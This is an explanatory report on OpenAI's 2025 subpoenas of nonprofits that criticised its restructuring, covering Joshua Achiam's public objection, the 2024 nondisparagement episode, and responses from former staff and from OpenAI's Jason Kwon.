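# OpenAI staff and alumni who publicly criticized OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas of nonprofits

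## August to October 2025: the subpoenas OpenAI sent to its critics

In the summer and autumn of 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, on at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. It issued them in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought, and said it wanted to learn whether Musk or another competitor was behind the critics. The critics called the subpoenas intimidation. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to them on October 10, 2025. Several former employees and a former board member also objected publicly.

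### The lawsuit behind the subpoenas

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people are paid for, benefits all of humanity. It later added a business arm, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. It then planned to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofits opposed this restructuring because they feared that the charity would lose control of the company and get too little in return. OpenAI dropped its first version of the plan in May 2025. The version it completed that October keeps the nonprofit in control and gives Microsoft a 27% stake, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. When the first known subpoenas went out in August,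 the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not yet decided whether to allow the plan.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with its chief executive, Sam Altman, sued the company in federal court in August 2024 (Fortune, 2025). He alleges that OpenAI took nearly $45 million from him on a false promise to remain a nonprofit. In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, and the board unanimously refused, according to Law360's case log, *Musk v. Altman et al*. In March Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to halt OpenAI's restructuring before trial, though she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust.

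OpenAI filed counterclaims on April 9, accusing Musk of a long campaign of harassment (OpenAI, 2025). *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) gives their legal basis as California's Unfair Competition Law and tortious interference, which means wrongfully damaging someone else's business relations, in this case by publicizing the offer. Musk asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims but lost on August 12, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025).

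The counterclaims gave OpenAI a lawful reason to look for people who had helped Musk. Its one lead was that Musk had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to help finance the bid. OpenAI itself said that Zuckerberg did not join the bid (Malay Mail, 2025).

American lawyers call the gathering of evidence before trial "discovery", and it extends to non-parties, meaning people and groups on neither side of the case. A lawyer can subpoena a non-party without first asking a judge. If the recipient objects in writing, the lawyer must decide whether the documents matter enough to seek a court order.

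### Seven nonprofits

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, lists the known recipients: Encode, The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). Encode, whose founder started it at 15, is an AI policy group with three full-time employees. The Midas Project monitors AI companies and has one employee. The San Francisco Foundation is an established charity that was asking the attorney general to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit.

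Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, linked four of the subpoena recipients to public campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring, in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. The Midas Project had co-published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company's history. The Midas Project and Encode were also behind an open letter asking OpenAI to be transparent about its plans. Ekō ran a petition, and Encode and LASST took part in another campaign, Not For Private Gain.

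Encode's subpoena is the earliest with a known date. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, dates it to early August and describes two documents, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. Calvin had been getting strange calls for several days, according to Al-Sibai, in *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*. Then, on a Tuesday evening, a sheriff's deputy knocked at the door as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

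On August 19, Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, was traveling in California when a roommate in Oklahoma texted that a man was at their door with legal papers. The man worked for a firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, again one for the organization and one for its founder. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, received a personal subpoena in August, and the institute itself received one on October 2. CANI had received its subpoena by September, when the San Francisco Standard reported on it. The dates of the subpoenas to the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō and LASST are not public.

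Of the seven groups, Encode has the clearest connection to the lawsuit. It had filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, on whether stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest. The brief supported some of Musk's arguments. According to Page, LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had filed no such brief. Page's list does not include the other three groups.

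Of the subpoena recipients, only the Future of Life Institute has a well-known gift from Musk, who gave it $10 million for research grants in January 2015, before OpenAI existed. Encode says that Musk has never funded it or spoken to it. The San Francisco Foundation says it told OpenAI's representatives, at a meeting months before the subpoena, that it had no relationship with Musk. Johnston pointed to The Midas Project's tax filing, which showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year. OpenAI suspected CANI partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the owners, an elderly couple, said the street used to be called Tesla Street. Most of this evidence comes from the groups themselves, but Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit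 that worked on California's AI safety law*, noted that OpenAI had offered little evidence against it. Page adds that Encode, LASST, Ekō and The Midas Project had all criticized Musk in public.

### The nine requests to Encode

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the list of what OpenAI asked Encode for, so nobody disputes its contents. The list has nine numbered requests for production, each naming a set of documents to hand over.

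Six of the nine requests concern Musk, Meta or the takeover bid. OpenAI asked for any records Encode had of Musk's involvement in founding Encode (no. 1), of coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit (no. 2), and of Encode's messages with any of them on those subjects (no. 3). No. 4 covers money Musk gave or considered giving, and no. 8 covers any involvement he had in the open letter. No. 9 covers the February 10, 2025 letter of intent, which set out the offer for OpenAI, and any other bid for the company. These requests are broad, and a lawyer for Encode could have argued about each of them, but OpenAI had an understandable reason to ask because it accuses Musk of orchestrating attacks on it. They were also easy to answer, since Calvin says Encode had no dealings with Musk to document.

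The other three requests are harder to connect to the case. No. 5 covers all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution. It asks only for "documents sufficient to show" the funding, meaning enough to establish the facts, while the other requests demand every document. But no. 4 already covered Musk's money, direct or indirect, so no. 5 added only the other funders. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors. That explains the request, though Musk was the only competitor whose alleged harassment was at issue in the counterclaims.

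Request No. 6 covers all documents on "the governance or organizational structure of OpenAI" and any actual or potential change to it, and does not mention Musk. OpenAI already has its own governance records, as thezvi remarks, so the request could only add what Encode and its contacts had written about them.

In request no. 7, OpenAI demanded every document and message Encode had about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". SB 53 is a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025. In August it was still a bill, which Encode was working to pass and OpenAI was trying to change. In a letter to Newsom, the company proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency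 or joined a framework such as the European Union's AI Code of Practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key parts of the law. A full answer to no. 7 would therefore have shown OpenAI how the bill's supporters were lobbying, and with whom. The request mentions Musk after the word "including", so it was not limited to material involving him.

Other recipients got similar lists. The subpoena to Johnston left out SB 53 but covered all of The Midas Project's funders, everything on OpenAI's governance, and documents about for-profit investment in OpenAI. LASST's reportedly also covered SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, a bill that might have barred OpenAI's conversion. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said its subpoena contained a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, followed by a demand for everything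 the foundation had on OpenAI's structure.

The governance request was the dangerous one for The Midas Project. It would have required Johnston to give OpenAI the source material for The OpenAI Files, which included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and the records of the open letter, which included private information about its signers.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that searching an organization's records for this much material is expensive, and that asking a court to cancel the subpoena costs just as much. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimates saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. It sent OpenAI a written objection, handed over nothing, and by Calvin's account never heard back. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for. But when he then tried to buy legal insurance, every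 insurer turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

### The court's order of August 2025

While the nonprofits were dealing with their subpoenas, OpenAI was in a related discovery dispute with Musk and Meta. It had asked the court to make Meta produce its documents on any bid for OpenAI. Meta answered that OpenAI should get them from Musk and his AI company, xAI. Musk's lawyers said that OpenAI already had them and that its "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case.

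The dispute went to a magistrate judge for a pretrial ruling. The court had earlier allowed OpenAI some discovery about Musk's attempts to acquire the company, but in August it said it was reconsidering because of how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on August 29 that the magistrate judge had blocked, for the time being, further discovery into the $97.4 billion offer and any involvement of Meta and Zuckerberg.

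The order postponed discovery on the bid and on Meta but did not rule on the nonprofits' subpoenas. Calvin later wrote that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI "more broadly" for its conduct in discovery, which is fair. thezvi, replying to Kwon, goes further than the order does by treating the rebuke as a judgment on what OpenAI had demanded of Encode. The order's subject overlaps with parts of the Encode subpoena, most clearly request no. 9, but not with the requests about funders, governance and SB 53.

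Encode, Calvin, The Midas Project and Johnston received their subpoenas before the order. Only the Future of Life Institute is known to have received one afterward, on October 2. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called the subpoenas "quite broad", like those to Encode. If the October one repeated the requests about Meta and the bid, OpenAI was asking an outsider for material on a subject the court had postponed five weeks earlier.

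### Calvin's thread

The San Francisco Standard reported on Calvin's subpoena in September, but at that point it appeared to be a set of questions about Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin had kept quiet about the subpoena's SB 53 request. He told Goldman he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI while the bill was still under negotiation. Then Newsom signed the bill, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve" it. On October 10, Calvin disclosed the SB 53 request on X.

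Calvin wrote in the thread that one could perhaps have argued OpenAI was acting in good faith if it had only sent a subpoena to Encode's office about its funders and any contact with Musk. He objected to the deputy at his home and the demand for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The requests do not name those people, but the word "all" covers them, especially in no. 7. Calvin concluded that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to "intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them". The motive is his inference, but anyone could check how broad the demands were once Kwon, defending them as routine, had posted the list.

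Calvin called this the most stressful period of his professional life and asked whether anyone believed that such conduct fitted OpenAI's mission. Johnston replied that OpenAI had, in effect, asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. By that evening Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, had reposted Calvin's thread and begun his comment by noting that he might be putting his own career at risk.

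## 10 October 2025: what Joshua Achiam wrote

Calvin had asked whether anyone believed OpenAI's conduct fit its mission. The question was especially relevant to Joshua Achiam, whose job was to keep the company to that mission.

Achiam, who has a Berkeley doctorate in AI, first came to OpenAI for an internship in 2017 and started full-time that December, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered his testimony at the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. His first job there was in safety research, Lopatto (2026) reported from the same trial.

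Achiam had clashed with Musk once before, in 2018. Musk told a meeting of nearly all the staff, then 50 or 60 people, that he was leaving OpenAI's board and wanted to move faster toward AGI on his own. Achiam testified that he called a race to AGI an "unsafe proposition", and that Musk called him a jackass. At the next such meeting, his colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass on it, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." Although Achiam told this story while testifying in OpenAI's favor, it suggests that he is not a friend of Musk.

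Altman put Achiam in charge of the new mission alignment team on September 25, 2024, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her departure the same day, and two key researchers left with her. Achiam reported to Altman and led a team of six or seven people. The team explained OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, and was supposed to make sure that the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. In AI research, "alignment" usually means something else, getting AI systems to do what people intend. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a long essay on his views, begins with an apology for having confused the two.

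Achiam was also not an obvious ally of the AI safety groups among the subpoena recipients. The posts collected in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* show that he counted himself among the people worried about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, but had little patience with most of the others. He put the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years at one in a million. He wrote that anyone who saw a 5–10% chance or more that AGI would immediately and intentionally kill everyone was "absolutely not thinking clearly". In 2023 he predicted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, would get AI researchers murdered. He had often quarreled with Calvin's part of the AI policy world before he spoke up for Calvin.

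### How the thread begins

Most people who heard about Achiam's thread on X heard only one line of it, "this doesn't seem great". The full text, which thezvi reproduced, is a fairly long argument that never uses the word "subpoena". Achiam relied on Calvin's account to explain what "this" referred to.

Achiam wrote that he had lately been describing his role as something like a "public advocate", so he would be remiss not to share his thoughts with the public. He also wrote that all the views were his own. These statements are slightly in tension, because he was speaking as a private person but gave his job as the reason for speaking.

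Achiam then wrote that his opinions on SB 53 were "entirely orthogonal" to the thread and that this was not the time for them. He repeated only his earlier view that whistleblower protections are important, and "in that spirit" he commended Calvin for speaking up. Calvin was an outsider describing what had happened to him, but Achiam gave his complaint the kind of respect people normally reserve for whistleblowers, who are usually insiders.

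Achiam then conceded that OpenAI has "a rational interest and technical expertise" in AI regulation, and wrote that it can and should work on bills like SB 53. He objected to how the company treated people on the other side, not to its lobbying. To explain his objection, he went back to what he called OpenAI's most significant crisis to date.

### The nondisparagement crisis of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a nondisparagement clause, which forbade them to criticize the company. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained the agreement and published its terms. In the passage that Futurism quotes, Piper wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they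 had already earned.

For many of them that stake was probably worth millions of dollars. Nondisclosure agreements are common in the technology industry, but Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual" in a Vox article quoted by Business Insider. People in the industry often accept a lower salary in exchange for equity, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for work they had already done. Piper also reported that when some of them objected, OpenAI threatened instead to shut them out of future share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, those sales were the main way to turn the equity into money.

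Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. Time puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticize OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

OpenAI reversed itself within a week of Vox's first report. On Saturday, May 18, Altman confirmed on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity and said that OpenAI had never used it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post, in which Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have. The following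 Wednesday, he, Kwon and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap took questions about it at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

On Thursday, May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. That covered people in Kokotajlo's position. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Kwon apologized for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us".

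Writing about this episode, Achiam called Kokotajlo "genuinely heroic", adding that the two disagreed about many things. He also wrote that he had been reassured at the time to see everyone "snapping into action to do the right thing". He thought OpenAI had understood its mistake and corrected it.

His account fits the dates only from when the story became public. In a message leaked to Vox and quoted by the blogger Hasnain, Kwon told employees that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote. Vox also found Kwon's signature on a separation letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose the equity. Altman had signed 2023 incorporation documents that gave the company handling OpenAI's equity wide discretion over what people had earned. Both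 men may have signed without understanding the papers. Even so, OpenAI left the threat in place for about five years, and it released its former employees only after one had refused to sign and a journalist had published the terms.

Johnston, of The Midas Project, also compared the subpoenas with the exit agreements, but he saw a habit beginning where Achiam remembered a mistake that OpenAI had corrected. He wrote that OpenAI had once tried to silence its own employees with similar tactics, and "now they're broadening their horizons" to charities. The two episodes are more closely connected than Achiam's thread suggests. In 2024 OpenAI freed most of its former employees to criticize it, and a full answer to the 2025 subpoenas would have given the company records of what some of them had then told its critics in private.

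### Trust, Musk and small choices

Achiam drew what he called a clear lesson from the 2024 crisis: if OpenAI wants to be "a trusted power in the world", it has to earn that trust, and it can lose all of it "if we ever even *seem* to put the little guy in our crosshairs" (emphasis his).

Achiam wrote that Musk was "certainly out to get us" and had an extensive reach, but that there was plenty on the public record to fight him with, and that there were many productive ways to engage on something like SB 53. He said OpenAI must not do things that turn it into "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He added that OpenAI has a duty to all of humanity and that the bar for pursuing that duty is "remarkably high".

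Achiam then said he believed that OpenAI by and large had the basis for such trust. He described his colleagues as "the most talented, humanist, compassionate people I have ever met", and said that "in our bones as an org we want to do the right thing always". He added that he would not be there if the company lacked an extremely sincere commitment to good. These remarks got much less attention. Goldman, writing the same day, quoted the lines about Musk and the frightening power but none of this praise. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* gave a fuller summary, including the 2024 comparison, but also left out the praise.

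The omission matters because without the praise Achiam sounds about to resign, whereas the full thread is an appeal to colleagues he admires. Readers can discount the praise a little because Achiam had a financial interest in OpenAI. At the trial, he acknowledged having held equity worth more than $10 million. But his argument depends on the praise being at least partly true, since there would be little point in appealing to his colleagues' consciences if he thought they had none.

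Achiam ended by writing that good organizations come to misuse power through "many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback", and that this can get worse unless someone speaks up once in a while. He called his own statement "my pushback".

This is a plausible explanation for the subpoenas. Timothy Lee, a journalist whom thezvi quotes, thought OpenAI might have hired lawyers who always use scorched-earth tactics and then failed to supervise them, though he doubted this was any better than deliberate harassment. The explanation also fits the exit agreements, if one believes Kwon that nobody caught the problem for years.

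However, "borderline" is a generous word for some of what OpenAI demanded. It may fit a broadly worded question about Musk's money, but it is harder to apply to a request for everything Encode had on SB 53, a pending bill. Someone had to decide to include that request, and a commenter named Simeon, replying to Achiam, attributed it to the people OpenAI had chosen to employ. Simeon did not expect the company to change while Lehane, whom he considered a career bully, worked there. If he is right, more pushback from colleagues would not be enough.

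The second difficulty is that pushback of the kind Achiam describes does the most good before a decision takes effect, and his came about two months after the first known subpoenas. By then Newsom had signed SB 53 and Encode had refused to hand anything over. Achiam did not say when he learned of the subpoenas or whether he had first objected inside the company.

### What the argument can and cannot support

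Put in order, and with one step that Achiam left for the reader to supply, the argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI can pursue its mission only if people trust it with a great deal of power.
2. It will lose that trust if it even seems to go after weak critics.
3. The subpoenas made it seem to be doing so.
4. OpenAI should therefore not do such things, even when it has a real enemy to fight.

Achiam did not claim that the subpoenas were unlawful or that anyone at OpenAI meant to intimidate Encode. Calvin made both accusations, and each is hard to prove. Settling the first would have required a court to rule on the requests, and the second depends on other people's intentions. Achiam's argument holds even if Calvin was wrong about both. It also holds if subpoenas are a routine part of litigation, since a routine step can still frighten a group with three employees. Achiam also granted that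 Musk was attacking OpenAI, which made it hard to dismiss him as naive about the lawsuit.

But Achiam's own example shows a problem with judging OpenAI's conduct by how it looks. For years outsiders did not know about the exit agreements, because the people who had signed them could not mention them. If the wrong lies in seeming to target the little guy, then OpenAI did almost nothing wrong until Vox reported on them, and a company could meet the standard by keeping its victims quiet. Achiam clearly did not believe that, since his contrast between a frightening power and a virtuous one is about what OpenAI becomes, whether or not outsiders notice. Yet he never said what was wrong with the subpoenas apart from the impression they gave.

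Achiam also didn't say which subpoenas would be acceptable. Calvin had allowed that a narrower subpoena might have been defensible. Achiam's remark about fighting Musk with public material hints at a stricter rule, under which OpenAI would leave the private records of small groups alone. But if one of these groups really had been taking Musk's money to attack OpenAI, the company would have had a good reason to ask for the records, even though the request would still have looked like a huge company pressuring a tiny charity. Achiam didn't explain how to tell that case from Encode's.

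Finally, Achiam did not ask for a specific remedy, such as an apology or a rule about when OpenAI may subpoena its critics. In 2024 the remedy had been obvious, because OpenAI could strike the clause from its exit agreements and release the people it had bound. thezvi, who praised the thread despite disagreeing with Achiam about the future of AI and OpenAI's good faith, suggested that the company say its lawyers had overstepped, apologize, and take steps to keep it from happening again. Kwon, who had apologized for the exit agreements in 2024, defended the subpoenas as routine.

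## October 2025: what former insiders said and how OpenAI answered

Of the insiders known by name to have publicly criticized the subpoenas, only Achiam still worked at OpenAI at the time. Field wrote that "current and former employees" had criticized them, but Achiam is the only current employee in the article. Goldman and thezvi, who both collected reactions, name no others. Some staff may have objected internally.

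### Five former insiders

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad that Calvin had told his story. He suspected that "almost nobody who works at OpenAI has a clue" about such things, and thought they should know. Adler no longer worked there and was guessing, but the SB 53 request had not been public until Calvin's thread. If he was right, that might also explain why Achiam waited until October to speak publicly.

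Adler also questioned how OpenAI's board could reconcile the subpoenas with its nonprofit duties. A charity's directors must serve its stated purpose, so they could not defend a legal tactic just by saying it was good for the business.

Kokotajlo, whom Achiam had called heroic, described the pressure to stay silent, which he knew from his own refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

Helen Toner was never an OpenAI employee, but she sat on its board and resigned after its failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. She wrote that some of the company's work was great, including its system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks, and its research on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. But "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work are really not", she wrote. She gave no evidence in the post for the charge of dishonesty. She also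 wrote that OpenAI employees asked her every so often how she saw the company now, which suggests that some of them had doubts about it that they didn't express publicly.

When the journalist Timothy Lee accused OpenAI of "scorched-earth legal tactics", Richard Ngo, a former governance researcher, replied that the phrase was "extremely hyperbolic". Ngo did not say that the subpoenas were justified. Lee answered that he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. thezvi thought the phrase was a slight exaggeration.

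The most detailed criticism came from Michael Page, OpenAI's former policy and ethics advisor, who argued point by point that OpenAI's conduct was not normal litigation practice. Before joining OpenAI, he was a litigation associate at the law firm Williams & Connolly and a staff attorney at Public Citizen Litigation Group, according to *Michael Page*, a profile from CSET, the Georgetown research center where he later worked.

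Page is almost certainly Page Hedley, the main author of the Not For Private Gain letter against OpenAI's restructuring. The newsletter Obsolete describes Hedley as a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. The Org's *Page Hedley*, a career profile, lists the same OpenAI job title and Cornell law degree that CSET gives for Page. It also says that Hedley founded and managed CSET's forecasting platform, Foretell, while CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry* names Michael Page as its project lead. In his thread, Page disclosed that he had worked at OpenAI and had "collaborated with several of the subpoenaed orgs" on the letter, which understates his role if he wrote most of it.

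### What the alumni had at stake

Most of these people had been fighting the restructuring for months. On April 11, 2025, two days after OpenAI filed its counterclaims against Musk, twelve former employees asked the court to accept an amicus brief (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). Adler, Kokotajlo and Ngo were among them. The group argued in the brief that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up its controlling role (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025).

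Another of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a declaration accusing Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the nondisparagement agreements. Markov had gone to work for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. Former employees who still held equity had a financial reason to keep quiet about the company.

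The judge refused to accept the brief, writing that it made factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". The court had accepted Encode's brief earlier, when it was considering whether to halt the restructuring. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes the order, suggests that this difference in timing may explain the two decisions.

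Twelve days after the alumni filed their brief, signers of the Not For Private Gain letter urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that more than 30 people signed the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees, among them Adler and Kokotajlo. Ngo is not on Goldman's list of former employees who signed, and Toner's name is on neither that list nor the brief.

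The letter's lead authors then organized the August 4 open letter on transparency with The Midas Project and a coalition of California nonprofits. Former OpenAI staff were among the signers, according to Encode (2025). One of the requests in OpenAI's subpoena to Encode was about the August 4 letter. Encode had the subpoena by early August, so OpenAI's lawyers must have finished the list of requests within days of the letter's release.

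These ties are a reason to treat the alumni as participants in the dispute, and they also gave the alumni something personal to lose. The Midas Project's subpoena covered the alumni's confidential conversations for The OpenAI Files. Encode and LASST presumably had correspondence about the Not For Private Gain letter, which the request for everything on OpenAI's governance would have covered. Page joked that he had escaped a subpoena by living in London, where the Hague Convention makes it harder to serve one. But OpenAI could have read his messages to Encode through Encode's subpoena.

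Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the same point about people still at OpenAI. Encode had been working on a bill to protect whistleblowers, so both current and former employees had probably spoken to it and would not have wanted OpenAI to see their texts. An employee thinking of talking to one of these groups could reasonably have worried that OpenAI was looking for its own leakers, though none of this proves that it was.

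### OpenAI's defense

Kwon replied to Calvin the same day and followed with a second post. He wrote that Musk was "trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit" and that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk's lawsuit. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and he found it strange that an AI safety group would side with Musk at all. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Kwon had the same questions about the other groups, some of them newly formed, because they had campaigned against the restructuring that Musk was trying to stop. O'Leary, the OpenAI lawyer, had said more sharply that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked about their funders, according to The Decoder.

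This is a reasonable suspicion about a very rich opponent who had already tried to buy the company. Kwon did not mention an indirect connection between Musk and Encode. Lapowsky reports in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* that Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which has in the past received money from Musk. (The institute has also funded the center that publishes Lapowsky's article.) The connection is thin, because Musk's well-known gift to the institute came in 2015, five years before Encode existed. But it may explain why OpenAI named the institute in two of its requests. It also makes those requests harder to answer than Calvin's denials about Musk suggest, since Encode may well have written to the institute, as one of its funders, about OpenAI.

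Kwon's other main argument was that the subpoena was routine. He wrote that a group that enters a lawsuit should expect a subpoena, which is not an accusation and carries no penalty, and that Encode could simply say so if it had no relevant documents. He also defended the demand for "all" documents on SB 53 as standard language that the lawyers on each side then negotiate down, and said that hundreds of other words in the list showed the real concern was Musk. Most of the requests were indeed about Musk, Meta or the takeover bid. Ray Seilie, a litigator, pointed out that OpenAI could have been harsher by demanding a deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath.

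Kwon denied that the subpoena was related to opposing regulation. He wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on how to align it with other standards. He added that staff were free to disagree with the company about such laws. This claim had some basis, since in 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Kwon had sent staff a note encouraging them to sign a letter supporting the bill if they wanted to.

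Kwon also explained why a deputy had come to Calvin's door. He wrote that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor, and that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers. He added that the vendor had called ahead to arrange a time, so the visit should not have been a surprise. Calvin remembers being so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. Both accounts could be true, because Calvin had been getting strange calls for several days and may not have understood what they were about.

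Many critics blamed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose reputation for rough politics had worried some OpenAI staff. Lehane once told an Amherst College audience that critics should have to pay "some type of price", at least by having the public learn who was behind them and why. That resembles Kwon's case for asking about funders. But OpenAI told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Lehane, ran discovery, and nobody has produced evidence that Lehane ordered the subpoenas. Still, the company's legal and policy teams were close. O'Leary, who had defended the subpoenas as a lawyer for OpenAI, later became its vice president of global policy.

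### Was it routine?

Page thought it was abnormal to subpoena Encode at all. Encode was not a party to the case and had only filed an amicus brief, which nonprofits often do and are very rarely subpoenaed for. Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the same case, and Page wrote sarcastically that he expected her subpoena was on its way. Encode's brief also did not explain why OpenAI subpoenaed groups that had not filed one.

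Page pointed out that Encode's brief already contained information about who had paid for it. This only partly answered Kwon, who wanted to know about Encode's backers in general. Page's better point was that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics, because the First Amendment protects people who support a cause. He accepted that Musk was an exception, because OpenAI had accused Musk of harassing it and could ask outsiders for evidence of that if its requests were narrow and it had good grounds for them. Page thought OpenAI had met neither condition, because the requests reached far beyond Musk and the only sign of a connection to him was that the groups opposed the restructuring.

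That was a very weak sign, because so many people opposed the restructuring for reasons of their own. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied to Kwon that most people working on AI safety were skeptical of it. OpenAI had plenty of evidence of this by August, including the brief from twelve of its own former employees. When asked in April about that brief, the company had pointed out that some of them now worked at Anthropic. It gave the same reply about the Not For Private Gain letter, whose organizers answered that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

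James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor with no connection to the campaigns, also doubted that the requests were relevant. He told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of the nonprofits would matter to the lawsuit, especially when the links were so speculative. He said Kwon's approach might be appropriate between two giant companies, but called it "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees, and compared the subpoenas to Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticized X.

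This difference in size also weakens Kwon's defense of the word "all". Lawyers often start with a broad demand and expect to bargain, but bargaining takes a lawyer, and Encode could afford one only because the lawyer worked for free. OpenAI's lawyers could also have asked for less, as they did in the request about Encode's funding. Even a narrower SB 53 request would have been about a bill with no obvious connection to a lawsuit over Musk's donations.

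thezvi's view was that sending subpoenas is routine, but that sending ones this broad because of an amicus brief is not. This seems the fairest reading of the evidence, though Page, with more experience of litigation, would not concede even the first half. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom thezvi calls "no friend to AI safety advocates", also read the list that Kwon had posted and told him that it did not support his account.

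### What became of the subpoenas

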